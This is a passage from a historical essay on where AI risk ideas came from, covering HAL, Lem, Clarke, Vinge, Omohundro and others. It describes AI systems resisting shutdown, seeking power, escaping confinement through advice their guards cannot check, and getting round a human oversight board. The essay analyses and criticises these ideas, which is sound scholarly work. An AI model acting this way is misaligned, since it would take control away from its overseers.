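The main evidence for an adviser's influence is another remark Kubrick made to Gelmis. He said most advanced computer theorists believed that a machine more intelligent than people and able to learn from experience would develop emotions such as fear and envy, and so could also have a nervous breakdown. Good is a possible source, since his 1965 paper considers an egotistical machine. But Kubrick named nobody, and he was defending a finished film, so he may have found theorists who agreed with him after he had made up his mind.

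The needs of the plot better explain why HAL turned on the crew. Shelidon's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a blog essay based on Piers Bizony's book about the production, describes early versions in which the voyage was a string of accidents and equipment failures. These were plausible but did not make a story, so Kubrick and Clarke needed an adversary, and the computer was the only other character on the ship. The essay is second-hand, but it fits the dates in the archive and Caras's remark about a change in the script.

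Kubrick had also just made *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which a Soviet machine automatically destroys life on Earth after an unauthorised American attack. The Soviets have built it so that nobody can switch it off, and they have not yet told the Americans that it exists. Kubrick therefore already knew that combining automation with secrecy was dangerous, and did not need to learn it from a computer scientist.

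Clarke's explanation is closer to earlier fiction than to anything Good or Minsky had published. The robot in Asimov's "Runaround" malfunctions because an order conflicts with one of its built-in laws, and the robot in his "Liar!" (1941) breaks down when both the truth and a lie would hurt someone. Asimov published both stories in *Astounding*, a magazine Kubrick had read as a boy. No document shows that Clarke or Kubrick was thinking of them.

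Most likely, Kubrick and Clarke made HAL a killer because the story needed one, and Clarke then worked out a reason. This inference is based on the order of the drafts, and a letter from Good in the archive could overturn it.

Technical people helped to make HAL, and the evidence of their help concerns what HAL can do and how it works. When a technical idea resembles a famous story, the storytellers may have taken it from a technical source. A researcher's description of a talking machine with a brain grown from neural networks may resemble *2001*, for example, but Good had published on such networks three years before the film opened. However, everything on record suggests that HAL's decision to kill the crew came from the storytellers.

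## Stanisław Lem and Arthur C. Clarke as writers of nonfiction

Eight months after *2001: A Space Odyssey* opened, its co-writer Arthur C. Clarke published an essay arguing that real machines would overtake people and then go on improving themselves. In Poland, Stanisław Lem, best known abroad for the novel *Solaris* (1961), had been writing stories and essays about intelligent machines since the 1950s. Their work makes it hard to sort AI risk ideas into those from fiction and those from technical reasoning. The table lists the relevant works in order of publication.

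| Year | Author | Work | Kind | What the machines do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1954 | Lem | "The Twenty-fourth Voyage" | Story | Bring order by turning people into discs |
| 1957 | Lem | *Dialogues* | Essay | Might match a human brain |
| 1962 | Clarke | "The Obsolescence of Man" | Essay | Succeed humans |
| 1964 | Lem | *Summa Technologiae* | Essay | Govern without understanding what they do |
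| 1964 | Lem | *The Invincible* | Novel | Defeat people without thinking |
| 1965 | Clarke | "Dial F for Frankenstein" | Story | Wake up by accident |
| 1968 | Clarke | "The Mind of the Machine" | Essay | Improve themselves in a chain reaction |
| 1973 | Lem | *Golem XIV* | Fiction | Lose interest in people's wars |

### Lem's education in cybernetics

Lem trained as a doctor. After the war he attended a science seminar in Kraków whose organiser, Mieczysław Choynowski, wrote to institutions in Canada and the United States asking for books. One of the books was Wiener's *Cybernetics*. *Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski, 2018) quotes Lem recalling that he taught himself English by reading *Cybernetics* with a dictionary. Lem therefore probably knew Wiener's work before he published any stories about computers.

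One of the earliest of these, "The Twenty-fourth Voyage", already has a machine in charge of a society. The space traveller Ijon Tichy visits a people whose workers starved when the factories no longer needed them. They asked a machine to bring perfect order to their planet without forcing anyone. It turned them into shiny discs and arranged them in patterns. Wiener had been warning about this kind of mistake since 1949. But Lem had not settled on one view of computers. In "Sesame", another story from the same years, he made fun of the belief that a computer could think creatively.

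Lem wrote *Dialogues* between 1954 and 1956. In eight conversations, it presents a discussion of cybernetics between Hylas and Philonous, whose names Lem borrowed from the philosopher George Berkeley. Hylas worries that cleverer machines will dominate people, and Philonous answers that people should not imagine that machines are all-powerful. According to Majewski, Lem thought that artificial brains would harm society mainly by encouraging thoughtless consumption.

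The discussion of central planning in *Dialogues* bears more directly on machine government. Lem argues that when a few people at the top make every decision, reports take longer to reach them and their orders take longer to come back. These delays make the economy swing. Suppose a country needs 100 tonnes of steel a month and makes 80, and each month the planners change output by whatever shortfall their latest figures show. If they know last month's output, they reach 100 at once and stay there. If their figures are a month older, output cycles endlessly through 80, 80, 100, 120, 120 and 100. If the figures are two months older, the swings keep growing.

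Lem compares such a government to a body that has to control its own heartbeat consciously. He was criticising the communist system he lived under, but his argument also suggests why a government might want a machine that could take in more information than a committee. The book's long original title mentions machines for governing, and Lem ends the book confident that people can use science to design a good society, though he later thought he had put too much faith in cybernetics.

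### A machine cleverer than its builder

Lem's argument in *Summa Technologiae* began with a shortage of scientists. He wrote that the number of scientific journals was doubling every fifteen years, and he expected the existing hundred thousand to become a million by 2000. (That rate would produce only a little over half a million.) He also reported that the number of scientists doubled every ten years while discoveries doubled every thirty. In thirty years there would be eight times as many scientists but only twice as many discoveries, so each discovery would need four times as many people. Since science could not keep recruiting at that rate, Lem expected it to need help from machines.

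If designing machines is like the rest of science, these figures are also evidence against Good's unstated assumption that each improvement is no harder than the one before.

Lem thought this help could come from an intelligence amplifier, an idea he credited to the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. It would multiply a person's thinking as a crane multiplies its operator's strength. Lem suggested that it might have an IQ of 10,000. That number is meaningless, because IQ tests rank people against one another, but he went on to describe a real difficulty. If an engineer writes the machine's program, the program limits how clever the machine can be, so it is unclear how anyone could build a machine cleverer than themselves.

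Lem answered that the engineer need not understand the machine. A man can jump over a ditch without being able to describe the mechanics of the jump, and parents produce a brain without knowing how brains work. Lem also described an experiment in which researchers fed powdered iron to single-celled animals in an aquarium and then influenced their movements with a magnet. The researchers had made a system they could control from parts they could not have designed. Lem therefore proposed building the amplifier as a "black box", a device whose users know its inputs and outputs but not what happens inside.

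Wiener had already warned that people might understand a machine's actions too late. Lem went further and described a machine that nobody, not even its builder, would ever understand.

In *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, Brown (2026) credits Lem with anticipating deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, in which engineers train a large network on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Lem discussed Rosenblatt's perceptron, an ancestor of those networks, as a promising design, and he was right that engineers would produce capable systems they could not explain. He was less successful with the hardware. Deep learning runs on digital computers, but Lem considered living cells and chemical solutions as well as electronics, and Majewski reports that in the 1950s Lem thought it absurd that digital computers might become smarter than people.

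### Government by a machine that wants nothing

Lem's argument about power begins with a proposal by Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of cybernetics in business, to give a steel mill a "brain" that would keep it running through changes in prices, supplies and demand, as a body keeps its temperature steady. Lem asked whether such a mill could ruin its competitors. Beer left questions of that kind to the owners. Lem replied that the machine would be making moral decisions anyway, whenever it cut jobs or wages to keep the mill in balance. If several companies had such machines, one that did its job too well could bankrupt the others and bring down the economy. He cited a chapter on the unpredictable results of such machines in the 1961 edition of Wiener's *Cybernetics*.

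The obvious remedy is a higher machine that regulates the others. Lem gives it the benevolent aim of a high and stable standard of living. As precautions, he requires it to publish every change it intends to make and lets a board of human advisers stop it.

The machine then calculates that population growth will lower the standard of living. It plans to put a harmless drug that reduces fertility into the water supply, but the board refuses. The machine keeps looking for other ways to slow growth. It finds that population growth falls as more people take a certain medicine for tooth decay, and it reports this to the board. The board's scientists test the medicine on animals and find that it does not affect fertility, so the machine goes on to promote it.

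Nobody knows that the medicine causes one genetic mutation and a popular baldness remedy causes another. Each mutation is harmless alone, but together they reduce fertility. The scientists missed this because their animals had never taken the baldness remedy. The machine has done what the board forbade, although it and everyone else followed the rules. It had no information about genes, so it was not hiding the reason from the board. Lem insists that the machine is a device that looks for statistical connections and uses the ones that help, not an "electronic Satan."

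Lem admits that the example is crude, and its biology is hard to believe. The mutations would take generations to spread, so the machine would have no connection to find for a very long time. But the argument requires only a machine that acts on correlations without knowing their causes, and advisers who can examine each proposal but cannot foresee how its effects will combine with everything else happening in the country.

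Lem's board carries out more or less the step-by-step human check that Wiener had relied on and still fails, which is Lem's most important addition to Wiener's warning. Lem also argues that the board can't solve the problem by refusing more often. It usually won't know whether a proposal is dangerous, and if it stops the machine whenever it is unsure, the country has no working regulator and may fall into chaos. Each refusal also closes only one route, so the machine tries another that is harder to recognise.

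A machine could gain power without wanting it if people gave it a task they couldn't do themselves, came to depend on the results, and lost the ability to judge its decisions. Butler's scholar in *Erewhon* had described a similar dependence on machines that produce goods. Lem applied the idea to machines that make decisions. He imagined that after a hundred years, every sixth child might have a short tail, or people in general might become less intelligent because clever people are harder to regulate.

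Lem rejected government by machine, even if the machine started with the right aim, because a society's aims change and the society might then come into conflict with the machine. He wanted scientists to use such machines to study society while people kept making the decisions.

In the same chapter, Lem dismisses the idea that thinking machines will revolt as an old myth about the devil, retold in technical terms. He says we should expect dangers we cannot yet imagine, and that thinking of machines as people or demons is a severe misunderstanding. So in 1964 a science fiction writer was already making part of the distortion charge while putting forward an AI risk idea of his own.

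### Lem's machines in fiction

In *Golem XIV*, Lem's best-known work about a superhuman machine, the American military develops a series of computers by a kind of artificial evolution and tries to instil fixed values in them, including loyalty to the national interest and obedience to the president. The fourteenth tells a group of experts that it has no interest in the Pentagon's military doctrine, and it doesn't change its mind when they threaten to dismantle it. In the passages that Brown quotes, the machine has no personality and shares only curiosity with human beings. The narrator says that humanity is in no danger of a takeover by machines like it, because it does not care about power.

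The story includes a problem that Lem's board of advisers never faced, a machine that does not adopt the values its makers intended. Lem explains this with the maxim that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave. Wiener had said much the same about clever slaves in 1960, and in 1964 he put a golem in the title of a book. Lem may have taken both the idea and the golem from him. But the golem, a clay servant brought to life, is a famous figure in Jewish legend, and any writer on obedience might have compared machines with slaves. The maxim is no better supported in the story than in Wiener's article.

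*Golem XIV* also leaves out the main point of Lem's 1964 argument in *Summa Technologiae*, that a machine could end up governing people without having any interest in power. The story's narrator reasons that a machine with no interest in power will not take it, which would reassure a reader who knew only the story.

*The Invincible* is closer to the essay. A spaceship crew lands on a planet where swarms of tiny machines, descended from robots that an alien expedition left behind, have driven everything else from the land. The machines have no plans and hardly any intelligence, but they defeat the crew because evolution has made them good at surviving. The novel therefore shows machines that are powerful without being ambitious, but it doesn't show people handing power to them, which the argument about government depends on.

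Lem had also read fiction about a takeover. The bibliography of *Summa Technologiae* includes Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930), in which a future human species breeds giant brains that come to rule it. But those brains are alive and seize control deliberately. According to the book's index, Stapledon appears only in the opening chapter, far from the discussion of the regulating machine, where Lem names Ashby, Beer and Wiener.

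### Clarke before and after Good

In "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke argued that the fear of our own creations was justified, even though he called it a tired cliché. He traced it back through *R.U.R.*, *Erewhon* and *Frankenstein* to Greek myth, and remarked that no self-respecting science fiction writer would still use it.

Clarke argues from evolution. Apes that picked up sticks and stones did better if they had clever hands and larger brains, so over many generations tool use turned them into humans. He thinks the thinking machine is the tool that will replace us, because engineers can improve machines far faster than natural selection can improve a species, and machines are better suited to life in space. Like Wiener two years earlier, he adds that even machines less intelligent than people might escape control because they work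 so fast. He thought that preparing the way for something better would be a noble purpose for humanity, so he did not mean his argument as a warning.

Clarke's comparison with the apes is misleading. The apes were replaced by their own descendants, and tools only affected which apes had children. Clarke's machines would replace people without descending from them. The example therefore shows that a tool can change its users, but not that it can replace them.

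Three years later he used the cliché himself in the short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", published in Playboy in January 1965. Engineers have just linked the world's telephone systems by satellite when every telephone on Earth rings. One of them suggests that the network now has more switches than a brain has nerve cells, and that it has become conscious. It begins to interfere with other equipment, as a baby might play with whatever it can reach. When the engineers try to shut down the satellites, they are too late.

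The essay came first, but the story doesn't illustrate it. In 1962 Clarke expected people to build thinking machines on purpose, whereas in the story one appears by accident because there are enough connections. Good's "critical size" had applied to a machine that somebody had designed to learn, and a telephone exchange doesn't become such a machine just by growing very large. An essay would have to explain how the connections came to produce thought. Clarke's engineer only offers a guess, and the story works well without the explanation.

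Clarke returned to the subject in *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay in the December 1968 issue of Playboy. He now had an argument for rapid progress that he had not made in 1962. He says that once machines are intelligent they will improve themselves in a "chain reaction", with each generation lasting perhaps only a few months. He quotes Good by name and uses his word "ultraintelligent". He also quotes Minsky's view that it is unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. Clarke's new argument therefore came from researchers, and he brought it to Playboy's readers, few of whom would have seen Good's paper.

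Clarke quotes Good's line about the last invention people need make, but leaves out the condition that the machine be docile. He is more interested in the word "need", and asks what people would do with themselves when machines did all the work. Most of his essay is about unemployment, boredom, art and education. He suggests a world population of about a million, and jokes that if machines thought this too many, they might order euthanasia for anyone with an IQ below 150.

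Clarke does raise the question of control. Good had written that building ultraintelligent machines would be playing with fire, and that people had once used fire to keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replies that this time "we may be the 'other animals'". But he then predicts that people and machines will live side by side without conflict, as the Amish do within American society. Eventually, he suggests, the machines will perhaps leave for other parts of the galaxy. He gives no reason why machines that far surpassed us would leave us alone.

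When Clarke finally describes a machine that puts itself beyond human control, he takes it from Fredric Brown's story "Answer" (1954), in which someone asks a new supercomputer whether there is a God. As Clarke tells it, the machine first makes sure that people no longer control its power supply and then replies, "Now there is." In the original, it answers first, and a bolt of lightning fuses the switch shut when a man reaches for it. Clarke's version makes the machine more calculating. He calls the story "an echo from the future", but he has given no argument that a machine would protect its power supply, and the story doesn't provide one.

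### Who could have read whom

Lem cites Wiener in *Summa Technologiae* and lists Turing's 1950 paper in the bibliography, but Good appears in neither the bibliography nor the index. Lem's account of machines cleverer than their builders came out the year before Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine. In his 1968 essay, Clarke describes Turing's test and quotes Good but does not mention Wiener.

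English-speaking researchers had little chance to learn from Lem's argument. The University of Minnesota Press published the first complete English translation of *Summa Technologiae* in 2013, almost half a century after the original. *Golem XIV* had been available in English since 1984, so for nearly thirty years English readers could read about Lem's machine that ignores power but not his full argument about one that acquires it. Lem probably didn't influence later warnings in English about systems that pursue a target in ways their makers can't follow.

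Lem was still not independent of the earlier English-language warnings, because he had learned English by reading Wiener, who wrote some of them. A likeness between Lem and a later researcher may only mean that both had read Wiener.

We also cannot tell from Lem's profession where his argument came from. He imagined a governing machine in a comic story before he analysed one in an essay, so the question may have come from fiction. The analysis came from cybernetics and does not depend on his stories. His fiction illustrates parts of it, though *Golem XIV* suggests a different conclusion.

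Clarke's case is more mixed. He based his argument that machines would surpass people on evolution in 1962 and on Good and Minsky in 1968, and his essay amplified a technical idea on that subject. He had much less to offer on whether people would keep control, and at the end he used Fredric Brown's story in place of an argument.

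## Vernor Vinge and the singularity

In 1962, Vernor Vinge, then a high school senior in Michigan, was trying to write a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. Good's essay on the baby Newton and Clarke's on the obsolescence of man date from the same year. Vinge later taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and won five Hugo Awards for his science fiction. He also gave the word "singularity" its meaning in discussions of AI, which is the point after which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. Of the people in this history, he is the most likely to have got an AI risk idea from fiction, because he wrote it himself.

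### The story Vinge could not write

Vinge recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he described his plot to his younger sister, who found it dull except for the part about a chimpanzee. He decided to write the chimpanzee's story first and leave "the important story, the one with a human hero" for later. He had "no technical knowledge of computers" at the time, but he reasoned that memory is the retrieval of information, so hardware ought to be able to help a mind remember.

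John W. Campbell bought the result, "Bookworm, Run!", for his magazine *Analog*, which printed it in March 1966. In the story, a chimpanzee called Norman has access to a computer that holds all the American government's files. He escapes from an underground laboratory while secret codes and aircraft manuals pour into his head faster than he can sort them. Readers can follow Norman easily because he is still a frightened animal who packs his favourite books and a spare pair of Bermuda shorts.

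The human version never appeared. Campbell rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else", according to Ramshackle Vampire's *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012). Accounts differ on whether Vinge had written the story or only proposed it. Campbell had been thinking about the subject since at least 1935, when he published his own story about a self-improving machine.

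Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025) calls Campbell's objection silly. Writers described space travel decades before NASA existed, and Campbell himself had published A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, a novel about superhumans. Chiang notes in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents* that J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) is generally thought to be the first novel about a superhuman intellect.

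A narrower version of Campbell's objection still holds despite these examples. A novelist can describe a superhuman mind from outside, just as a novelist who can't build a spaceship can describe what it does. But if the plot depends on a plan that only such a mind could think of, the novelist has to think of it. Many writers have avoided the problem. In Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), an operation turns a man of very low intelligence into a genius, but only by human standards, and the effect wears off. The SF Encyclopedia lists it among several stories in which a character's intelligence rises and then falls.

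### From a plotting problem to a forecast

Vinge used the same device in "True Names" (1981), a novella about computer hackers for which Minsky later wrote an afterword. The hackers fight an opponent called the Mailman, who answers only after long delays and turns out to be a program that runs too slowly to hold a conversation. During the fight, two of them take over so much of the world's computing power that they briefly become superhuman, then give up that power.

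Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled realising there that once machines matched human intelligence, "the creative impetus would not be from us", so what followed would be in some sense unknowable. He published the idea in a 900-word piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, where physicists' equations stop giving usable answers.

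In the *Omni* piece, Vinge also wrote that the singularity already haunted a number of science fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. He added that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead would have to include a nuclear war in the intervening years to keep the world intelligible.

In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge found another way around the problem. His characters shut themselves in "bobbles", fields in which no time passes, and come out some time after 2250 to find the Earth's cities empty. Some of them think humanity became ultraintelligent and left. Ramshackle Vampire believes Vinge favoured this explanation, though Vinge never confirms it in the book. Extermination would also explain the empty cities, so the characters cannot tell from their evidence whether the singularity was a triumph or a disaster.

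Vinge also wanted to write about a galaxy full of civilisations. For the short story "The Blabber", which later grew into the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he invented a law of nature that allows superhuman intelligence only in some regions of space. The Alexandrian, a review site, describes this law as a way to cheat the singularity. Vinge therefore treated the singularity as a real constraint on his stories for years.

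### The paper of 1993

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described four ways this might happen:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
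- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

The second resembles Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", and the third is the idea Vinge had started with at school. He thought the third was probably easier than building an artificial mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had also hoped it would be safer. But a reader of a draft pointed out that it could produce "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge admitted that a newly designed mind might be kinder than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

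Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates mainly on progress in computer hardware, though he reported that experts disagreed widely about how much hardware would match a human brain. At a workshop in 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another minority thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the first gap would close in about 15 years, around 2007, and the second in about 50 years, around 2042. Vinge thought that if the second group was right, the singularity might never happen, because hardware would become too complex for engineers to keep improving.

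Vinge quotes Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion to describe what happens next, and adds a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests a change through the survival or death of the animals that have it. People can imagine the result first, which Vinge says lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He expected machines to speed up this kind of simulation again.

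To argue that the future becomes unpredictable, Vinge needs to claim that the new minds would not only be faster but would also have thoughts and motives that people could not follow. Speed alone would only bring the same outcome sooner. In *Marooned in Realtime*, for example, one group of slightly superhuman people works out how to extract antimatter from the sun and build a time machine, and only two years later a slightly cleverer group finds both projects boring.

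In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, reproduced by Elon University, Vinge said that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". This claim is too strong. Samuel could not foresee every move of his checkers program, but he could predict that it would try to win and would get better at it. Someone who knows what a cleverer player wants can often predict the result without knowing the moves. Vinge's claim is much more plausible if people don't know the machine's aims either.

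He also made predictions about life after the singularity. He expected minds to exchange information far faster than speech allows, and to be able to copy and merge parts of themselves. He thought humanity might become extinct, or that minds much like ours might survive only as components inside larger ones. If the future were completely unknowable, he would have had no reason to expect any of this, and no more reason for fear than for hope. So unpredictability alone does not show that the singularity would be dangerous. Vinge thought it would be dangerous mainly because nobody could control the machines.

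### The prisoner who thinks a million times faster

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them physically or building rules into them. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly and allow only limited access to outside data. He argued that over a period of years the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

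Those years pass quickly for the masters, because one minute for them is a million minutes, or nearly two years, for the prisoner.

| Time outside | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | 57,000 years |

Vinge's prisoner thinks a million times faster than its guards, so if a guard takes ten minutes to read and answer a message, the prisoner has the equivalent of nineteen years to plan the next one. Wiener had worried that people would understand a machine's actions too late to stop it. Vinge's prisoner cannot act directly, but the guards still have very little time to understand its advice.

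The example has limits. In the prisoner's nineteen years of thought, the guard writes only a few hundred words, and a prisoner who needs the result of an experiment must wait for someone outside to carry it out. Vinge doubted that a dog thinking for a thousand years would reach one human insight. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weakly superhuman", and expected a "strongly superhuman" mind to differ from ours in more than speed. He thought a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which could still be tens of thousands of years for the mind.

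Vinge's argument is strongest on the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Guards who ignored all the prisoner's advice would be fairly safe, but they would have built an expensive machine for nothing. If they follow advice they can't fully check, they may be helping the prisoner escape. Vinge doesn't consider that they could limit themselves to advice that is easy to check, such as a mathematical proof.

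Vinge also gives no reason why the machine would want to escape. Most readers who imagine themselves locked in a house will want to get out, so the example supplies the motive without an argument. Vinge says a machine like Good's would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. But rabbits did not design people, and engineers at least have a chance to choose their machines' goals.

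Good had described a similar escape in his 1970 paper. In a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the machine recommends that its operators be well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It then replaces them with robots so that nobody can switch it off. Vinge mainly added the difference in speed, which makes it easier to see why the guards might fail.

Vinge objected to Drexler's other proposal. He thought rules strict enough to be safe, such as Asimov's laws, would make a machine less capable, and competition would then favour machines without them. He thought competition would also defeat an outright ban. He mentioned the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and said such a law would only ensure that someone else built them first. Butler's scholar had made a similar point about competition in *Erewhon*.

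Vinge concludes from this that if the singularity can happen, it will. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places such speculation between what the philosopher Karl Popper called technological prediction and what he condemned as prophecy. An engineer who says that a certain kind of box will not hold a certain kind of machine is making a technological prediction. The claim that history will produce the machine whatever people decide is closer to prophecy. Competition alone doesn't prove that claim, because rivals sometimes agree to limits and keep them.

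### Is a plotting problem evidence?

Vinge suggested in 1993 that science fiction writers may have been the first to feel the effects of the approaching singularity. When they tried to write specific stories about what technology might do, they increasingly found "an opaque wall across the future". Earlier writers could set godlike minds millions of years in the future, but Vinge wrote that even interplanetary empires now seemed to belong to a time after humans.

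Vinge's evidence that others felt this is thin. He cites four works to show that the idea spread between the 1960s and the 1980s. Three are fiction, and two, "Bookworm, Run!" and the piece in *Omni*, are his own. Nine of the paper's thirty listed sources are fiction.

Suppose a hundred careful novelists assume that superhuman minds will arrive by 2030, and none can write a believable story set in 2100. Their failure may show something about what follows from the assumption, but it can't show that the assumption is true, because they would have the same trouble if nobody ever built such a machine.

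The failure is hard to interpret even as evidence about what would follow, because novelists need things that forecasters don't. If machines killed everyone in 2031 and covered the Earth with solar panels, the result would be easy to describe, but a novelist would have no characters left. Conversely, writers have filled many books with faster-than-light travel, which physicists have good reason to think impossible.

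Still, plotting a story can expose gaps in a general forecast. A novelist has to decide who runs the power stations and what people do all day. If every answer depends on the decisions of a mind the novelist cannot imagine, a forecaster who assumes the same mind should not be confident about the answers either. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge (2005) recommended using stories in roughly this way, telling his audience to work out a variety of credible scenarios rather than accept any "single grand projection." Two years later he gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

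### Ulam's sentence and Lukasiewicz's aside

The word "singularity" had appeared in this kind of discussion long before 1982. In his obituary *John von Neumann* (1958), the mathematician Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

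The phrase has an exact meaning in mathematics. Near an essential singularity, a function neither approaches a single value nor simply grows without limit. The function *e*^(1/*x*) has one at *x* = 0. It is about 22,000 at *x* = 0.1 and about 0.00005 at *x* = −0.1, and the gap widens closer to zero. Both men would have known this, though Ulam may have meant only a sudden break.

The sentence is weak evidence for what von Neumann thought. Ulam put the previous remark in quotation marks but only summarised this one, so the word "singularity" may be Ulam's. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) also said he had written the draft "in haste".

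Ulam's sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines either. Von Neumann (1955) had written in a magazine essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, that even smaller technological changes than those then expected profoundly transform political and social relationships, and Ulam's sentence could be about the same subject. Von Neumann had also lectured on automata that build more complex automata, but nothing on record shows that he connected them with the singularity. Vinge pointed out the difference in 1993, writing that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge recalled in 2001 that he had looked for precursors when writing the NASA paper, so he may well have found Ulam's sentence only after using the word "singularity" for years.

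The engineer Julius Lukasiewicz came closer to Vinge's idea in "The Ignorance Explosion" (1974), which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. He wrote that "a merely intelligent man" was unlikely to be able to predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device. Vinge's main claim about prediction in *Omni*, nine years later, was the same. Lukasiewicz used Good's term and echoed the opening of Good's 1965 paper, so he probably started from that paper. He made the point in passing, without naming it or developing a theory of what it meant for forecasting. Vinge does not cite him.

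Vinge may also have known some of Good's ideas early on. In a note to the 1993 paper, he asks for help finding the source of Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", the principle that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He clearly remembered hearing about it sometime in the 1960s. But he had begun "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, three years before Good's best-known paper.

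No letter or interview shows that Campbell's rejection gave Vinge the idea of the singularity, and by his own account the decisive moment came on a scientific panel. But he had run into the difficulty while trying to write a story, spent years working around it, and believed that writers had felt it first. So it is fair to say that his version of the claim that people cannot see past superhuman intelligence came from fiction, though from his work as a writer rather than from anyone's plot. Lukasiewicz seems to have reached the same claim separately, from Good's nonfiction.

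Vinge credited the intelligence explosion to Good. His argument about confinement answers Drexler, and fiction only illustrates it.

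## Risk ideas that began in technical argument

Vinge never explained why his imprisoned machine would want to get out. Fourteen years later, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason that does not depend on machines resembling prisoners. His argument is now one of the central ideas in AI safety research, along with the orthogonality thesis, the shutdown problem and the worry that training can give a system the wrong goal. Some of the people who developed these ideas were keen to keep them separate from fiction. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote for the Singularity Institute that they were interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". Of all AI risk ideas, these should be the least likely to have a precedent in fiction.

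### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that a machine with a harmless goal could still do harm. He gave a ten-minute version in Memphis in March 2008. His main example in the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

Suppose the robot can act in the world as well as on the board, and always does what it expects will lead to the most and best chess. Even if it doesn't fear death or enjoy power, it has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it would play no more games once it was off. It also has a reason to break into other machines, because it could play better with more computing power. And it has a reason to protect its goal, because it would play less chess if someone changed that goal to checkers.

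Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in advanced systems of any design unless engineers deliberately counteracted them. He took his theory from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without ever being better off. A machine that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove circular preferences like these. Omohundro thought it would end up like the rational agent of economic theory, which scores every outcome and tries to get the highest expected score.

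Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro and restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek similar means. He listed self-preservation, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He avoided the word "drive" because an agent can do something for instrumental reasons without having a drive to do it, as people do when they file their tax returns. He also argued that a machine with a modest goal might still keep acquiring resources. A machine built to make exactly 32 paperclips could use them to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as it had no better use for them.

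Both arguments assume a machine that pursues outcomes in the world and considers any action that would affect them. Ordinary chess programs choose only among legal moves, which don't include preventing a shutdown. They have beaten the best human players for decades without resisting being turned off, so great skill does not produce self-preservation by itself. But they are weak evidence about the machines Omohundro had in mind, which make long-term plans in the world.

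Writers did not usually assume that self-preservation would follow from a robot's other goals. Asimov, for example, gave his robots a separate law requiring them to protect themselves. If Omohundro is right, that law was hardly necessary, because a robot that has to carry out orders already has a reason to survive.

### Three cases out of four

Critics had often objected that people who expect machines to seek power are projecting human instincts onto them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tested this objection mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They described an environment by its possible states and the actions that lead from one to another, without specifying a goal. Then they asked which actions would be best for most goals an agent might have.

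A small example shows the main idea. An agent can either let someone switch it off or go on to one of three other end states. It stays forever in whichever state it reaches, and it maximizes its long-run average reward. Suppose the rewards of the four states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so being off is best in one case out of four and carrying on is best in the other three. With 999 other end states, carrying on would be best in 999 cases out of 1,000.

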